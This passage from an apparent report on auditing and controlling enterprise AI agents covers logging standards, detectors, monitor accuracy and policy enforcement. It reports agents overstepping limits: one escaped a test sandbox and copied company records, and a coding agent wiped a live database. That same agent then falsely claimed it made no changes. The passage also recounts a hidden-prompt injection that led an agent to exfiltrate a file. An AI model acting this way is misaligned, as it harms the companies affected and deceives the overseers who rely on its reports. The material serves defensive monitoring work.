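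Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers, published its notice on 1 November. In *Security Disclosure*, Allam (2026) confirms that an attacker gained access to the environment variables of "a subset of organizations" but doesn't say how many there were or how the attacker got in.

Read and McCarthy traced what happened to two companies' keys after a breach at one of these platforms, which they don't name. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested stolen keys from several organisations in a one-minute sweep. Four days after one key was first tested, someone used it to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours, and around 90% succeeded. The key's policy allowed calls to be routed across regions worldwide, so the service slowed only about 6% of them. Before the theft, the traffic had come mainly from the platform's own servers, but the first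 test came from a home internet address. Restricting keys to the platform's addresses would have blocked that test, but it would not stop a thief working from inside the platform.

The November breach most like the Drift case was at Airbyte, which copies data between companies' systems and stores the credentials for doing so. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026) describes how an attacker got in on 16 November through two weaknesses, one of them an MCP server with insufficient security controls. The attacker first accessed credentials at 6:20 p.m. Pacific time, and Airbyte escalated the matter as a security incident at 10:36. For about 20% of its cloud customers, Airbyte either confirmed that the attacker had read their credentials or could not rule it out. Airbyte found no evidence that the attacker took the data it was copying for customers.

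On 25 November the attacker used access from the same incident to publish altered versions of Airbyte's software. For a few hours, these versions could send credentials to an outside server. Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived, narrower ones. Customers had to revoke the exposed credentials themselves in each connected application, and Tricot warns that a credential remains usable until they do.

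WorkOS, which sells sign-in and access tools, reports in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that an agent escaped its test environment while a security researcher was testing it with the ARTEX attack kit. The agent found an internal WorkOS tool that was reachable from the internet and signed in with a predictable credential meant for local development. WorkOS reports the loss of sales and support records, including contact details and excerpts from customer conversations, but no theft of customers' tokens.

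The agent first reached the tool on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then, the agent had finished copying records in bulk. WorkOS learned whose agent it was after publishing its first notice, when the researcher came forward with request details and timestamps that investigators could match to the company's logs.

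## Joining records from separate systems

WorkOS needed an outsider's help to identify the agent in its systems. A company investigating its own agents can avoid this by deciding in advance what each system will record and giving the records a shared identifier.

### What a usable record contains

A usable record has nine fields: the agent, the instance (which running copy of the agent acted), the user whose authority the agent used, the task, the tool, the parameters sent to the tool, the result, the time and the policy ruling. The ruling records whether company policy allowed the action and why.

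The table below shows an invented log of the invoice agent's task with those fields. It omits four that are the same in every record: the agent ("invoice-agent"), the instance ("copy-17"), the user ("accounts-clerk") and the task ("7c1e…b618").

| Time (UTC) | Tool | Parameters | Result | Policy ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01:52 | Mail: read message | Message 8841 | Outside sender, one PDF attached | Allowed |
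| 10:01:58 | Document store: search | Contract for supplier 4471 | One contract found | Allowed |
| 10:02:14 | Finance: update bank details | Supplier 4471, account ending 902 | Changed from account ending 316 | Allowed, no approval required |
| 10:02:20 | Chat: post note | Accounts channel | Note posted | Allowed |

An investigator who starts from the changed account can search for the task and find the email. The old account number is also recorded, so staff can reverse the change. The log shows that the agent read the email 22 seconds before the change, but it doesn't prove that the email supplied the new number. To check that, someone would have to compare the number in the PDF with the one in the finance record, which is possible only if the company still has the message.

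The fields come from several places. The delegated token names the user and the agent, the workload certificate can identify the instance, and the finance system can confirm the result. The software around the model, often called the agent's framework, has the task and the tool call.

### An identifier that travels with the request

Engineers already have a standard way to label a task that crosses several systems, called W3C Trace Context. When the task starts, the framework generates a long random number, the trace ID. Each operation within the task also gets a shorter ID of its own. The framework sends both with every request, in a field called "traceparent":

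```
00-7c1e9f0a42b85d36e1f7a9034cd2b618-a3c5187be2904f6d-01
```

The parts are the format version, the trace ID, the calling operation's ID, and a flag for whether the caller is recording this trace. The receiving system keeps the trace ID, creates a new ID for its own operation and stores the caller's ID as the parent. An investigator can then rebuild the order of calls even if the systems' clocks disagree. If the finance system's clock were 30 seconds slow, sorting the invoice agent's records by time would put the change of bank details before the email.

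A finalised Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal reserves a place for "traceparent" and two related fields in each MCP request. It mostly documents what some software libraries already did, so that others don't choose different names and break the link. According to MCP's *Server Context*, the protocol's Ruby library passes the fields through unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system. Even with library support, an MCP server could therefore receive the trace ID with every call and never record it.

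The finance system behind the MCP server may also discard the ID, particularly if another company runs it. Many systems return a reference number when they accept a change, and the framework can link the records by storing that number with its own record of the call.

Any program can send any value as a trace ID, so an attacker with a stolen token could leave the ID out or copy one from a legitimate task. Investigators should also check that the agent and user in each record fit the task.

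### Common field names and their status

Even when records share a trace ID, they are awkward to search if one product calls a field "user" and another calls it "principal". Two open standards address this, one from software engineering and one from security.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing. Its basic record is a span, which covers one operation from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the spans of an agent's task forming a tree, called a trace, with the agent's run at the top and a span below it for each model call and tool call. VS Code Copilot produces full traces, while OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code had trace support only in beta.

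OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's name, ID and version, the conversation, the requested model and any error. The fields for running an agent don't include the policy ruling or the person who authorised the task, so a company has to add those itself.

OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are unfinished. They are labelled "Development", and in June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that exports these records, but advises against treating the field names as fixed. One version replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name" (Greptime, 2026). Under OpenTelemetry's rules, existing tools should keep producing the old version unless the user opts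 in to the new one, so a company may have both. A search for the new name would miss every agent that still uses the old one and give no error message.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) does the same job for security products. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI operations, including the model and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processed, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, maps an agent's tool calls to OCSF's existing category for API activity, so a SIEM that already reads OCSF can ingest them.

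The director who led OCSF's founding reported in an AWS post that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, would ratify the framework as a standard by June 2026. The proposed standard was still a draft in late August, when Russia submitted *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026) for a September meeting. Companies can use OCSF without ratification. Its maintainers have started working with OpenTelemetry's maintainers to bring the two closer.

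A SIEM converts incoming records to common field names, groups them by trace ID and runs searches across the result. An analyst could search for every change an agent made to bank details during a task that had no human approval. The SIEM can also compare records from different sources. If the invoice agent's framework recorded 40 changes last week and the finance system recorded 41 under the agent's name, someone should look at the extra one. Neither search shows that a change was harmful, but both would be impractical with the company's previous, separate logs.

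### Three places to record

A company can record an agent's actions in the agent's framework, in the application the agent calls, or in the operating system the agent runs on.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's framework | The goal, the model's replies, the tool calls and their parameters | What a tool or a command does after the framework starts it |
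| Application | The change itself, often with old and new values | The reason for the change and usually the task it belonged to |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | Actions on other companies' servers, and the purpose of any action |

The framework's log is the easiest to read, but it depends on the agent's software working properly. If the invoice agent runs a script, the framework might record only "execute script" and a success message. The application's log is better evidence of what changed because the agent doesn't write it. For the invoice agent, the most useful logs to join are the framework's and the finance system's. The operating system's log matters most for coding agents, which start many other programs on machines the company controls.

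*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the model's replies with operating-system records, without requiring developers to change the agent. The system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. An agent normally encrypts its traffic to the model by calling a standard library, so AgentSight attaches probes to that library's read and write functions and copies the text while it is unencrypted. Other probes record when the agent, or any program it started, launches a program, opens a file or connects to the network.

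AgentSight then tries to match each action to the reply that led to it. It records which program started which, so it can trace a command back to the agent through several intermediate programs. It also looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both. Zheng and colleagues describe the linking as heuristic, which is more accurate than their claim elsewhere that these signals "definitively establish" cause and effect. An agent working on several things at once could easily produce two actions that fit the same reply.

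In one test, a web page with a hidden prompt led a coding agent to read a system file listing user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37 that covered the whole sequence from the web page to the outgoing connection. A second language model read the result and rated it a likely attack. The test shows that the records can be joined in a realistic case, but one attack is not enough to estimate an error rate.

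Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed one agent, Claude Code, on three tasks. The slowdown was 3.4% for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. The 4.9% amounts to 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds. They ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, and don't report how much the runs varied. A model's response time can vary by more than a second, so the individual figures are rough, though a large slowdown seems unlikely. They also don't report the cost of the second model.

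AgentSight has other limits. An agent with its own built-in encryption code might never call the library functions that AgentSight watches. If an agent schedules a job for midnight, the system's scheduler starts it, so both the family tree and the time window may fail to connect the job to the agent. An agent with full administrator rights might be able to switch the probes off. The company can't install AgentSight on a vendor's servers, so it can't use it to monitor an invoice agent that runs there.

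### Protecting the log

Someone who hijacks an agent may try to alter the records afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different fingerprint. Each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. If an intruder edits the third record in the invoice agent's log, h₃ and all later fingerprints no longer match.

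An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the chain, so the company has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a separate system that the intruder can't reach. If it does so every minute, the intruder can change at most the last minute of records without detection. The chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged or a record that was false from the start.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. They also want a person to approve any request to delete logs before it runs, which would have stopped the patching agent in their scenario. Removing write access takes some care, because the agent's framework has to send its records somewhere. A separate collector can accept new records but offer no way to edit or delete old ones. A hijacked agent could still submit false records, so the application's log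 remains necessary as a check.

Booth and colleagues asked in their February paper how agents could log both actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Hash chains and separate collectors do much to protect a record of actions. Intent is harder to log because the main source is text the model produced, and protecting that text from tampering doesn't make it accurate.

### Volume and personal data

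Agents' logs are bulky partly because the framework resends the task's history to the model at every step, so a log of every model call stores the early messages again and again. If a task has n steps and each adds k tokens of text, the log contains

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. As an illustration, 20 steps of 1,000 tokens each would fill 210,000 tokens of log, although the task produced only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. A log that stores each message once and refers back to it would be less than a tenth of the size and lose nothing. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging but don't specify a method.

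Engineers often save money by sampling, for example by keeping one trace in ten. That works for measuring a system's speed, but the company would have only a 10% chance of keeping the trace of the one task in which a supplier's account was changed wrongly. It would be safer to keep the nine fields for every task and save money by storing less of the full text of prompts and replies.

The full text also raises privacy problems, because a prompt to the invoice agent might include a supplier's email signature, home address and bank details. OpenTelemetry warns that message fields are likely to contain personal data, and tools that follow its conventions generally don't record prompts and tool arguments unless someone turns that on. With that default, the company's log would show that the agent updated bank details, but not the supplier or account number.

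A company can record selected parameters, such as the supplier number, and keep the full messages in a separate store with tighter access and earlier deletion. Wang advises that before companies turn on content capture, they decide what to filter, how long to keep the content and who can retrieve it. The Drift attackers searched support cases for passwords and keys, which an archive of prompts may also contain. But early deletion can remove evidence of frauds that come to light only after many months.

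### How Wisp traced a wiped database

In July 2026, Wisp, which makes software for managing blogs, published *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a first-hand account of joining records that nobody had designed to fit together. A returning user had logged in and received a new account because the company's live database was empty. The application logs contained no record of a mass deletion, and recent software releases didn't explain the loss either.

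The team then checked the database's own records. The user table had three rows, all created after the suspected incident. The database had counted almost no deleted rows, and its internal statistics marked the tables as newly created, so something had removed and rebuilt the tables rather than just deleting their contents. The history table for Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, was missing, while a section of the database that Prisma didn't manage was intact. This suggested that a Prisma command had removed the tables.

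The team then looked for a place where someone could have run such a command against the live database. They found a leftover working folder on a developer's machine, with owner-level credentials in a settings file. The automated release system used only two safe Prisma commands, and the cloud provider's audit logs contained nothing relevant.

Claude Code, the coding agent that had worked in that folder, saves a transcript of each session. The team searched nearly 2,000 transcripts for destructive Prisma commands and found one in the right period. At 14:32:39 UTC, the agent had run a command that compares database structures. The command needs a scratch database it can wipe and rebuild, and the agent had given it the address of the live database. The first new user row appeared at 14:33:51, 72 seconds later.

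Wisp writes that this match made a likely explanation certain. The timing alone doesn't make it certain, because the new row shows only that the wipe happened before 14:33:51, not how long before. The stronger evidence is that the command in the transcript would cause exactly the damage found in the database and leave the same section intact. Together with the timing, this makes the explanation convincing.

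The transcript also shows why intent and results need separate records. Just before the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that the live database was "completely healthy" and that it had made no changes. An investigator with only the agent's account would have ruled the agent out, but the command's parameters and the database's records contradicted that account.

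The transcript was a file on the same machine where the agent ran commands, so an agent with ordinary access to the developer's files could probably have changed it, although Wisp calls it immutable. Wisp attributes the transcript's survival to "luck, not design". If the company had sent the agent's records to a separate collector and labelled its database connections with the trace ID, one search might have replaced most of the investigation.

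### Actions that left no record

Wisp's investigation worked because both the agent and the database had left evidence. Joining records can't recover an action if the system where it happened keeps no log, or if the company can't see that log, as with the personal mailbox in the mass-mailing case.

Sometimes a joined record at least shows where information is missing. If the invoice agent's framework recorded a call to an outside currency converter, one branch of the trace would end at that call. The company would know when the call happened and what the agent sent, and could ask the converter's owner for the missing records.

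An unregistered agent may not produce a trace at all. Wang notes that spans appear only if the framework or added software produces them, so a salesperson's home-made assistant could work for months without creating one.

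## Telling harmful agent behaviour from normal work

A joined log of the invoice agent's task has the same four rows whether the supplier really changed banks or a fraudster wrote the email. To tell the two apart, a company needs a detector, which is any method that flags actions for someone to examine. Its detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The delay between the action and the alert also matters.

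Many security products look for malicious behaviour, which works poorly for agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that an agent does what its user asked, with the user's rights, and proposes checking whether the tool is authorised instead. That works for unregistered agents, but a hijacked invoice agent is still authorised, so the company also has to examine what the agent does.

### Fixed rules

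A fixed rule checks a few fields of a record and raises an alert when they meet a condition. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an agent changes the bank details of more than three suppliers in an hour. This would catch an agent that follows the hidden PDF instruction to change the details of a whole group of suppliers, but not a single fraudulent change. A fixed rule can run as soon as the record arrives, or before the action if the rule is in the path of the request.

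Narrow rules can be very accurate. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a monitor that enforces rules such as requiring a user's consent before an action. The monitor blocked every violation and raised no alerts on the 50 harmless dialogues in each case study. The perfect detection rate is partly a result of the test design, which used constructed case studies and assumed that the monitor extracted every relevant fact correctly.

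Broader rules cover more attacks but also interrupt more ordinary work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests. Generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Baselines of past behaviour

A statistical baseline describes what an agent usually does, and the detector flags large departures from it. A common measure is the z-score:

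z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's count, μ is the past average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies. If the invoice agent changes six suppliers' bank details on an average day, with a standard deviation of two, a day with 14 changes has a z-score of 4. A company that investigates scores above 3 would check that day's changes. The cause might be an attack, or a bank merger that gave many suppliers new account numbers. A single fraudulent change on a quiet day would not raise the score above 3, so this check would not catch it.

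Baselines also go out of date when the agent changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends measuring normal variation by running an agent repeatedly on the same task with the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory held fixed. Few companies can hold all of these fixed for long in daily use. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour may shift while its public name stays the same, which makes some changes hard to notice. If a company needed 10 days of records to build a baseline and something about the agent changed every 14 days, the baseline would be current for only four days in every 14.

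*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a mild version of this problem by making a small model's choices more random on a set of airline tasks. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.818 before the change. After the change, it scored 0.793 with the old baseline and 0.814 with a new one. The drop with the old baseline is small and could be due to chance, since there were only 41 successful runs after the change. A new model or an extra tool would probably alter the agent's behaviour more, but the experiment tested neither.

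Frequent rebuilding can teach the detector to treat an undetected attack as normal if the records behind the new baseline include it. *MCPShield* (2026) compares the recent behaviour of tools that agents call through MCP with their behaviour in an earlier period, but does not treat change alone as malicious. A language model gives a high score only if a tool's behaviour conflicts with its description or has risky side effects. This should reduce false alarms after ordinary updates, provided the description is accurate.

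### Sequences of actions

The order of events can reveal harmful behaviour, but counts ignore it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from the tool calls in an agent's normal runs. It works out which tools usually follow which, splits each run into short sequences, and has a language model summarise the conditions under which each sequence occurs. It then checks whether a new run's sequences have appeared before and, after that, whether their conditions hold. The invoice agent would fail the first check if it changed bank details before looking up the contract, and the second if it changed one supplier's details after an email about another.

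The researchers tested the detector on a simulated procurement agent at a car manufacturer. With the two best language models, it found 93% of the abnormal runs. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test. If the sample had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, which would fit the paper's other figures, the detector wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of the normal runs.

Liu and colleagues also tested their detector on a real system, an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's testers staged attacks by injecting 140 abnormal sequences, including one that moved a verification step to after the final report. The detector found 132 of them. The results include no false-alarm rate for this test, so it is unclear how much ordinary work the detector would have interrupted. The detector also needs the record of a run before it can assess the run, so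 an alert may come after the damage.

A detector that follows a run in progress could respond sooner. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) models an agent as moving between a limited number of states and checks for signs of trouble, such as looping. On recorded runs of a coding agent, the strictest setting produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures, which were failed tasks rather than attacks. The monitor also can't raise an alert until 10% of an average run has passed. It raised too many alerts on data with few distinct kinds of action, which might also happen with an agent that has only four tools.

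Any sequence model may fail to detect email fraud, because an invoice agent can read the fraudulent email, find the contract and change the account in the usual order.

### Comparing the task with the actions

Another method compares what the agent did with what someone asked it to do. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines an agent's departure from its task as the first step at which the run can no longer match any acceptable way of doing the task.

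An agent's later steps may look correct even after it has done something harmful. A hijacked invoice agent might change a second supplier's details, then return to the original task and post the usual note. A monitor that checked only the last few actions would miss the change.

How well a monitor can compare an agent's actions with its task depends on how precisely the task is stated. "Handle today's invoices" could cover almost any change of bank details, whereas "update supplier 4471 if the new account matches the signed contract" gives the monitor a specific condition to check. Writing tasks this precisely takes time and removes some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

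The monitor also needs records from every system involved. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists incomplete specifications and delayed events as causes of false alarms, and actions outside the monitored systems as a cause of missed detections. If the mail log arrives 90 minutes after the finance log, a legitimate change may at first appear to have no matching email. The paper recommends recording the time of an event separately from the time the monitor processed it, so that a late record can correct the finding.

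### A second model as reviewer

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies suggest using a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy before they run. Auto mode in Claude Code is similar but checks individual actions, using a model-based classifier that reviews each tool call and can block it. When the classifier correctly blocks a harmful call, it prevents the harm rather than reporting it later. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, keeps an internal log of the behaviour it wants to catch. In one case an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches, and in another an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

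The classifier works in two stages. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests of it.

| Test data | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

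In a stress test reported in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions and flagged 19.8% of the harmless ones. The test used 128 constructed scenarios based on routine engineering jobs, such as cleaning up old code branches, and varied how specific the instructions were. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were actions that never reached the third tier of checks. The difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate shows how much a detection rate depends on which actions the testers choose.

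People may be no better than automated classifiers at spotting dangerous commands. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports on an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of injected dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The study supported a commercial decision by Anthropic to make auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer found a blocked action in about 10% of its recent sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier works, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

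Language models can also review ordinary security logs. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared several methods on 51 abnormal and 24 normal scenarios from laptops and servers. The rule-based tool Wazuh found 16 of the abnormal scenarios and raised one false alarm, a statistical detector found 13 and raised none, and the best language model found 45 and raised two. Twenty-four normal scenarios are too few to estimate the false-alarm rates reliably. A detector that wrongly flags one normal case in ten would still have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms in 24 cases.

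A reviewer may place too much trust in the agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested methods for detecting when an agent falsely reported success in simulated customer-service runs. When each method could flag 10% of the runs, the best AI judge found 13% of the false reports and a simpler statistical classifier found 72%, although half of the classifier's flags were wrong. The judges tended to rate a task as more complete if the agent said it was. The agent at Wisp called a wiped database "completely healthy", and a reviewer would have needed the database's own records to see that this was false.

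Good results may not last either, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are harder to monitor.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key or password that no legitimate task needs and that gives access to nothing valuable. The company leaves it where an intruder or a straying agent might look, such as a settings file near the invoice agent's real configuration. Any attempt to use it raises an alert. This method needs no baseline of normal behaviour, so it keeps working when the agent's model or tools change.

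False alarms should be rare, though a security scanner that tests every key it finds could set one off. An agent might also try the decoy after its own key fails, with no attacker involved, but the company would still want to know about that.

Decoys can reveal misuse quickly. WorkOS took five days to notice the agent that had signed in with a predictable credential. If that credential had been a decoy, its first use would have raised an alert. Decoys would also be well suited to catching the thieves whom Read and McCarthy traced, who quickly tested several stolen keys.

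The detection rate depends on where the decoys are and how many credentials the intruder tries. A hijacked invoice agent already has permission to change bank details, so it can commit fraud without touching a decoy.

### Why most alerts are false

Harmful actions are usually rare compared with ordinary ones, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with figures that come from no source, that a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The detector flags 95% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

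10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only 9.5 of about 1,010 daily alerts (0.94%) are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them all takes 84 hours of work a day. Raising the detection rate to 100% would still leave the share of real alerts under 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would raise that share to almost half.

The published tests give little reason to expect such low rates. Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce 4,000 false alarms in a million harmless tool calls. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found that most flags are false alarms at realistic failure rates. Confirming a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of harmless cases, far more than the 24 or 50 in some of these tests.

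Grouping actions into tasks can help, depending on how the detector uses the groups. Suppose each task has 20 actions, so there are 50,000 tasks a day, and the ten harmful actions are in ten different tasks. The last row of the table shows an alternative in which the company looks first at the 2% of actions that could do serious damage, such as changes to bank details, and these include eight of the ten harmful actions.

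| What the company reviews | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged action | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| Every task with a flagged action | 990 | 9.5 | 1% |
| Tasks the detector flags as a whole, with the same error rates | 50 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Flagged actions that could do serious damage | 20 | 7.6 | 28% |

The second row barely improves on the first because the false alarms are scattered across many tasks. The improvement would be larger if one unusual task often set off several alarms, since an analyst could dismiss them together. The third row assumes that the detector is as accurate on whole tasks as it was on single actions. Judging whole tasks gives it more context, but at the 6% to 7% false-alarm rate implied by the procurement test, it would raise more than 3,000 false alerts a day.

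Ranking by possible damage produces the best list in this example but puts two harmful actions at the end. To refine the ranking, a company can multiply the likely loss by the chance that the alert is real. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $500, so it should come before a 20% chance of a $100 mistake, which is an expected loss of $20. The six agencies also recommend reviewing high-risk incidents first, including cases where a person refused an agent's action.

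The company still has to decide how many false alarms it will accept. *Recursive Governance* (2026) treats the alert threshold as a budget for false alarms. A person reviews most alerts while the agent keeps running, and the company isolates the agent only if its behaviour departs very far from normal or keeps departing from it. Lazer and colleagues describe monitoring agents that respond to a first alert by retrieving more logs and checking related users and machines. These agents may save analysts time, which could let the company accept more false alarms, but they can also make mistakes.

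### How quickly detection has to work

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) says Cathedral ran the operation under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report what they find. The test was therefore authorised, but Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum.

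The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He said that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

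The 12 hours may not cover the whole effort. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. The accounts give no times for the first entry or the first alert, so it is unclear how long detection took or how much the monitoring missed. Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so each has a reason to favour its own version.

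In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing. Two of the three told Anthropic they had not previously detected the activity, according to Fortune (2026).

A log that arrives 90 minutes late still leaves time to interrupt a 12-hour intrusion, but a nightly review might not. The invoice agent posted the note 28 seconds after reading the email, so if it could also send the money, the company would need a check that runs before the payment.

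## Limiting, approving and stopping an agent's actions

An alert about the invoice agent's change of bank details arrives after the finance system has made the change. To prevent the change, the company has to intercept the request. A policy decision point determines whether company policy allows the request, and an enforcement point in the request's path can hold or block it. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend a central policy decision point that checks every request while the agent is running.

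### One request and its ruling

Suppose the company runs the invoice agent on its own servers and has three rules, written here in an invented notation:

```
allow  invoice-agent  read contracts
hold   invoice-agent  update bank-details
       until an accounts manager approves
deny   everything else
```

The first rule lets the agent read the contract without delay. The change of bank details takes longer.

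1. The model chooses the finance system's update operation and fills in supplier 4471 and the account ending 902.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call and identifies the agent from the certificate that secures the connection. Oswal and Cadeddu warn against taking the identity from the message itself, because the agent could then claim to be anyone.
3. The enforcement point describes the request to the policy decision point. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, use four parts for this: the principal (the invoice agent), the action (update), the resource (supplier 4471's bank details) and the context (such as the time and the new account number).
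4. The policy decision point applies the second rule and returns its ruling. In the design by Raghav and colleagues, who work for a vendor of agent software, a ruling can carry an obligation, which here is a manager's approval.
5. The enforcement point holds the call and notifies the manager. If the manager approves, it forwards exactly the call that the manager saw. If the manager refuses or misses a deadline, it returns a refusal to the agent.

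*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. If the finance system can also import supplier records from a spreadsheet, the invoice agent might try that. The third rule would block the import, as long as the request passes through an enforcement point.

### Where to put the enforcement point

| Place | What it can block | What bypasses it |
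|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agents and their tools | Any call that passes through it | Direct calls to a system, and agents that run inside business software |
| Target application | Any change to its own records, whoever requests it | An older interface that doesn't apply the rule |
| Host (the machine the agent runs on) | Programs, file access and network connections | Harmful requests over a permitted connection, and agents on other companies' machines |
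| Identity provider | New tokens and unnecessary permissions | Tokens it has already issued, and API keys from elsewhere |

A gateway lets the company keep one set of rules for all four of the invoice agent's systems. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that conventional gateways allow or deny access to a whole interface, such as payments, but the specific payment is usually what matters. The gateway therefore has to read the parameters of each call.

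Controls in the target application are the hardest to bypass because every change to the application's records has to go through it. But customers can set only the rules the application's maker supports, and the finance system has no record of the email that prompted the change.

Developers often put checks inside the agent's own software instead. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the weakest arrangement, since the same fault can disable both the agent and its checks. They accept it when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions and deals with no outside parties, and when nobody outside the company will question its conduct. The invoice agent has few actions, but it reads email from strangers, so it doesn't meet these conditions.

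### What it costs to check every action

Oswal and Cadeddu divide the control of agents into five functions, which they call primitives. Discovery finds agents, identity proves which agent is making a request, and governance decides whether to allow the action. Attestation records that decision in a form that outsiders can verify. Supply chain checks the agent's components, including its model and the descriptions of its tools. They argue that each function covers a failure the other four can't. The control system they built includes the first four, and separate tooling handles supply chain.

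Their system refuses any action that the customer hasn't defined, and it records the refusal so that an operator can define the action if it is legitimate. It keeps one row for each type of undefined action, because an agent that retries endlessly could otherwise fill the table. The row contains the names of the parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. The system also checks a kill switch on every request, so an operator can block an agent's next action without waiting for its credential to expire.

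The paper lists four costs:

- Every action waits for a network round trip, a policy check and a write to storage. If the system also signs each record before it replies, requests queue behind one another. At 20 milliseconds per signature, an invented figure, it could handle at most 50 actions a second. Signing later removes the queue but delays the protection against tampering.
- Each agent needs a helper program to obtain its credentials, which has been the biggest obstacle to adoption.
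- When the control system is unavailable it refuses everything, so its outages stop every agent.
- A controlled agent takes several times as much code as an uncontrolled one, although later agents can reuse most of it.

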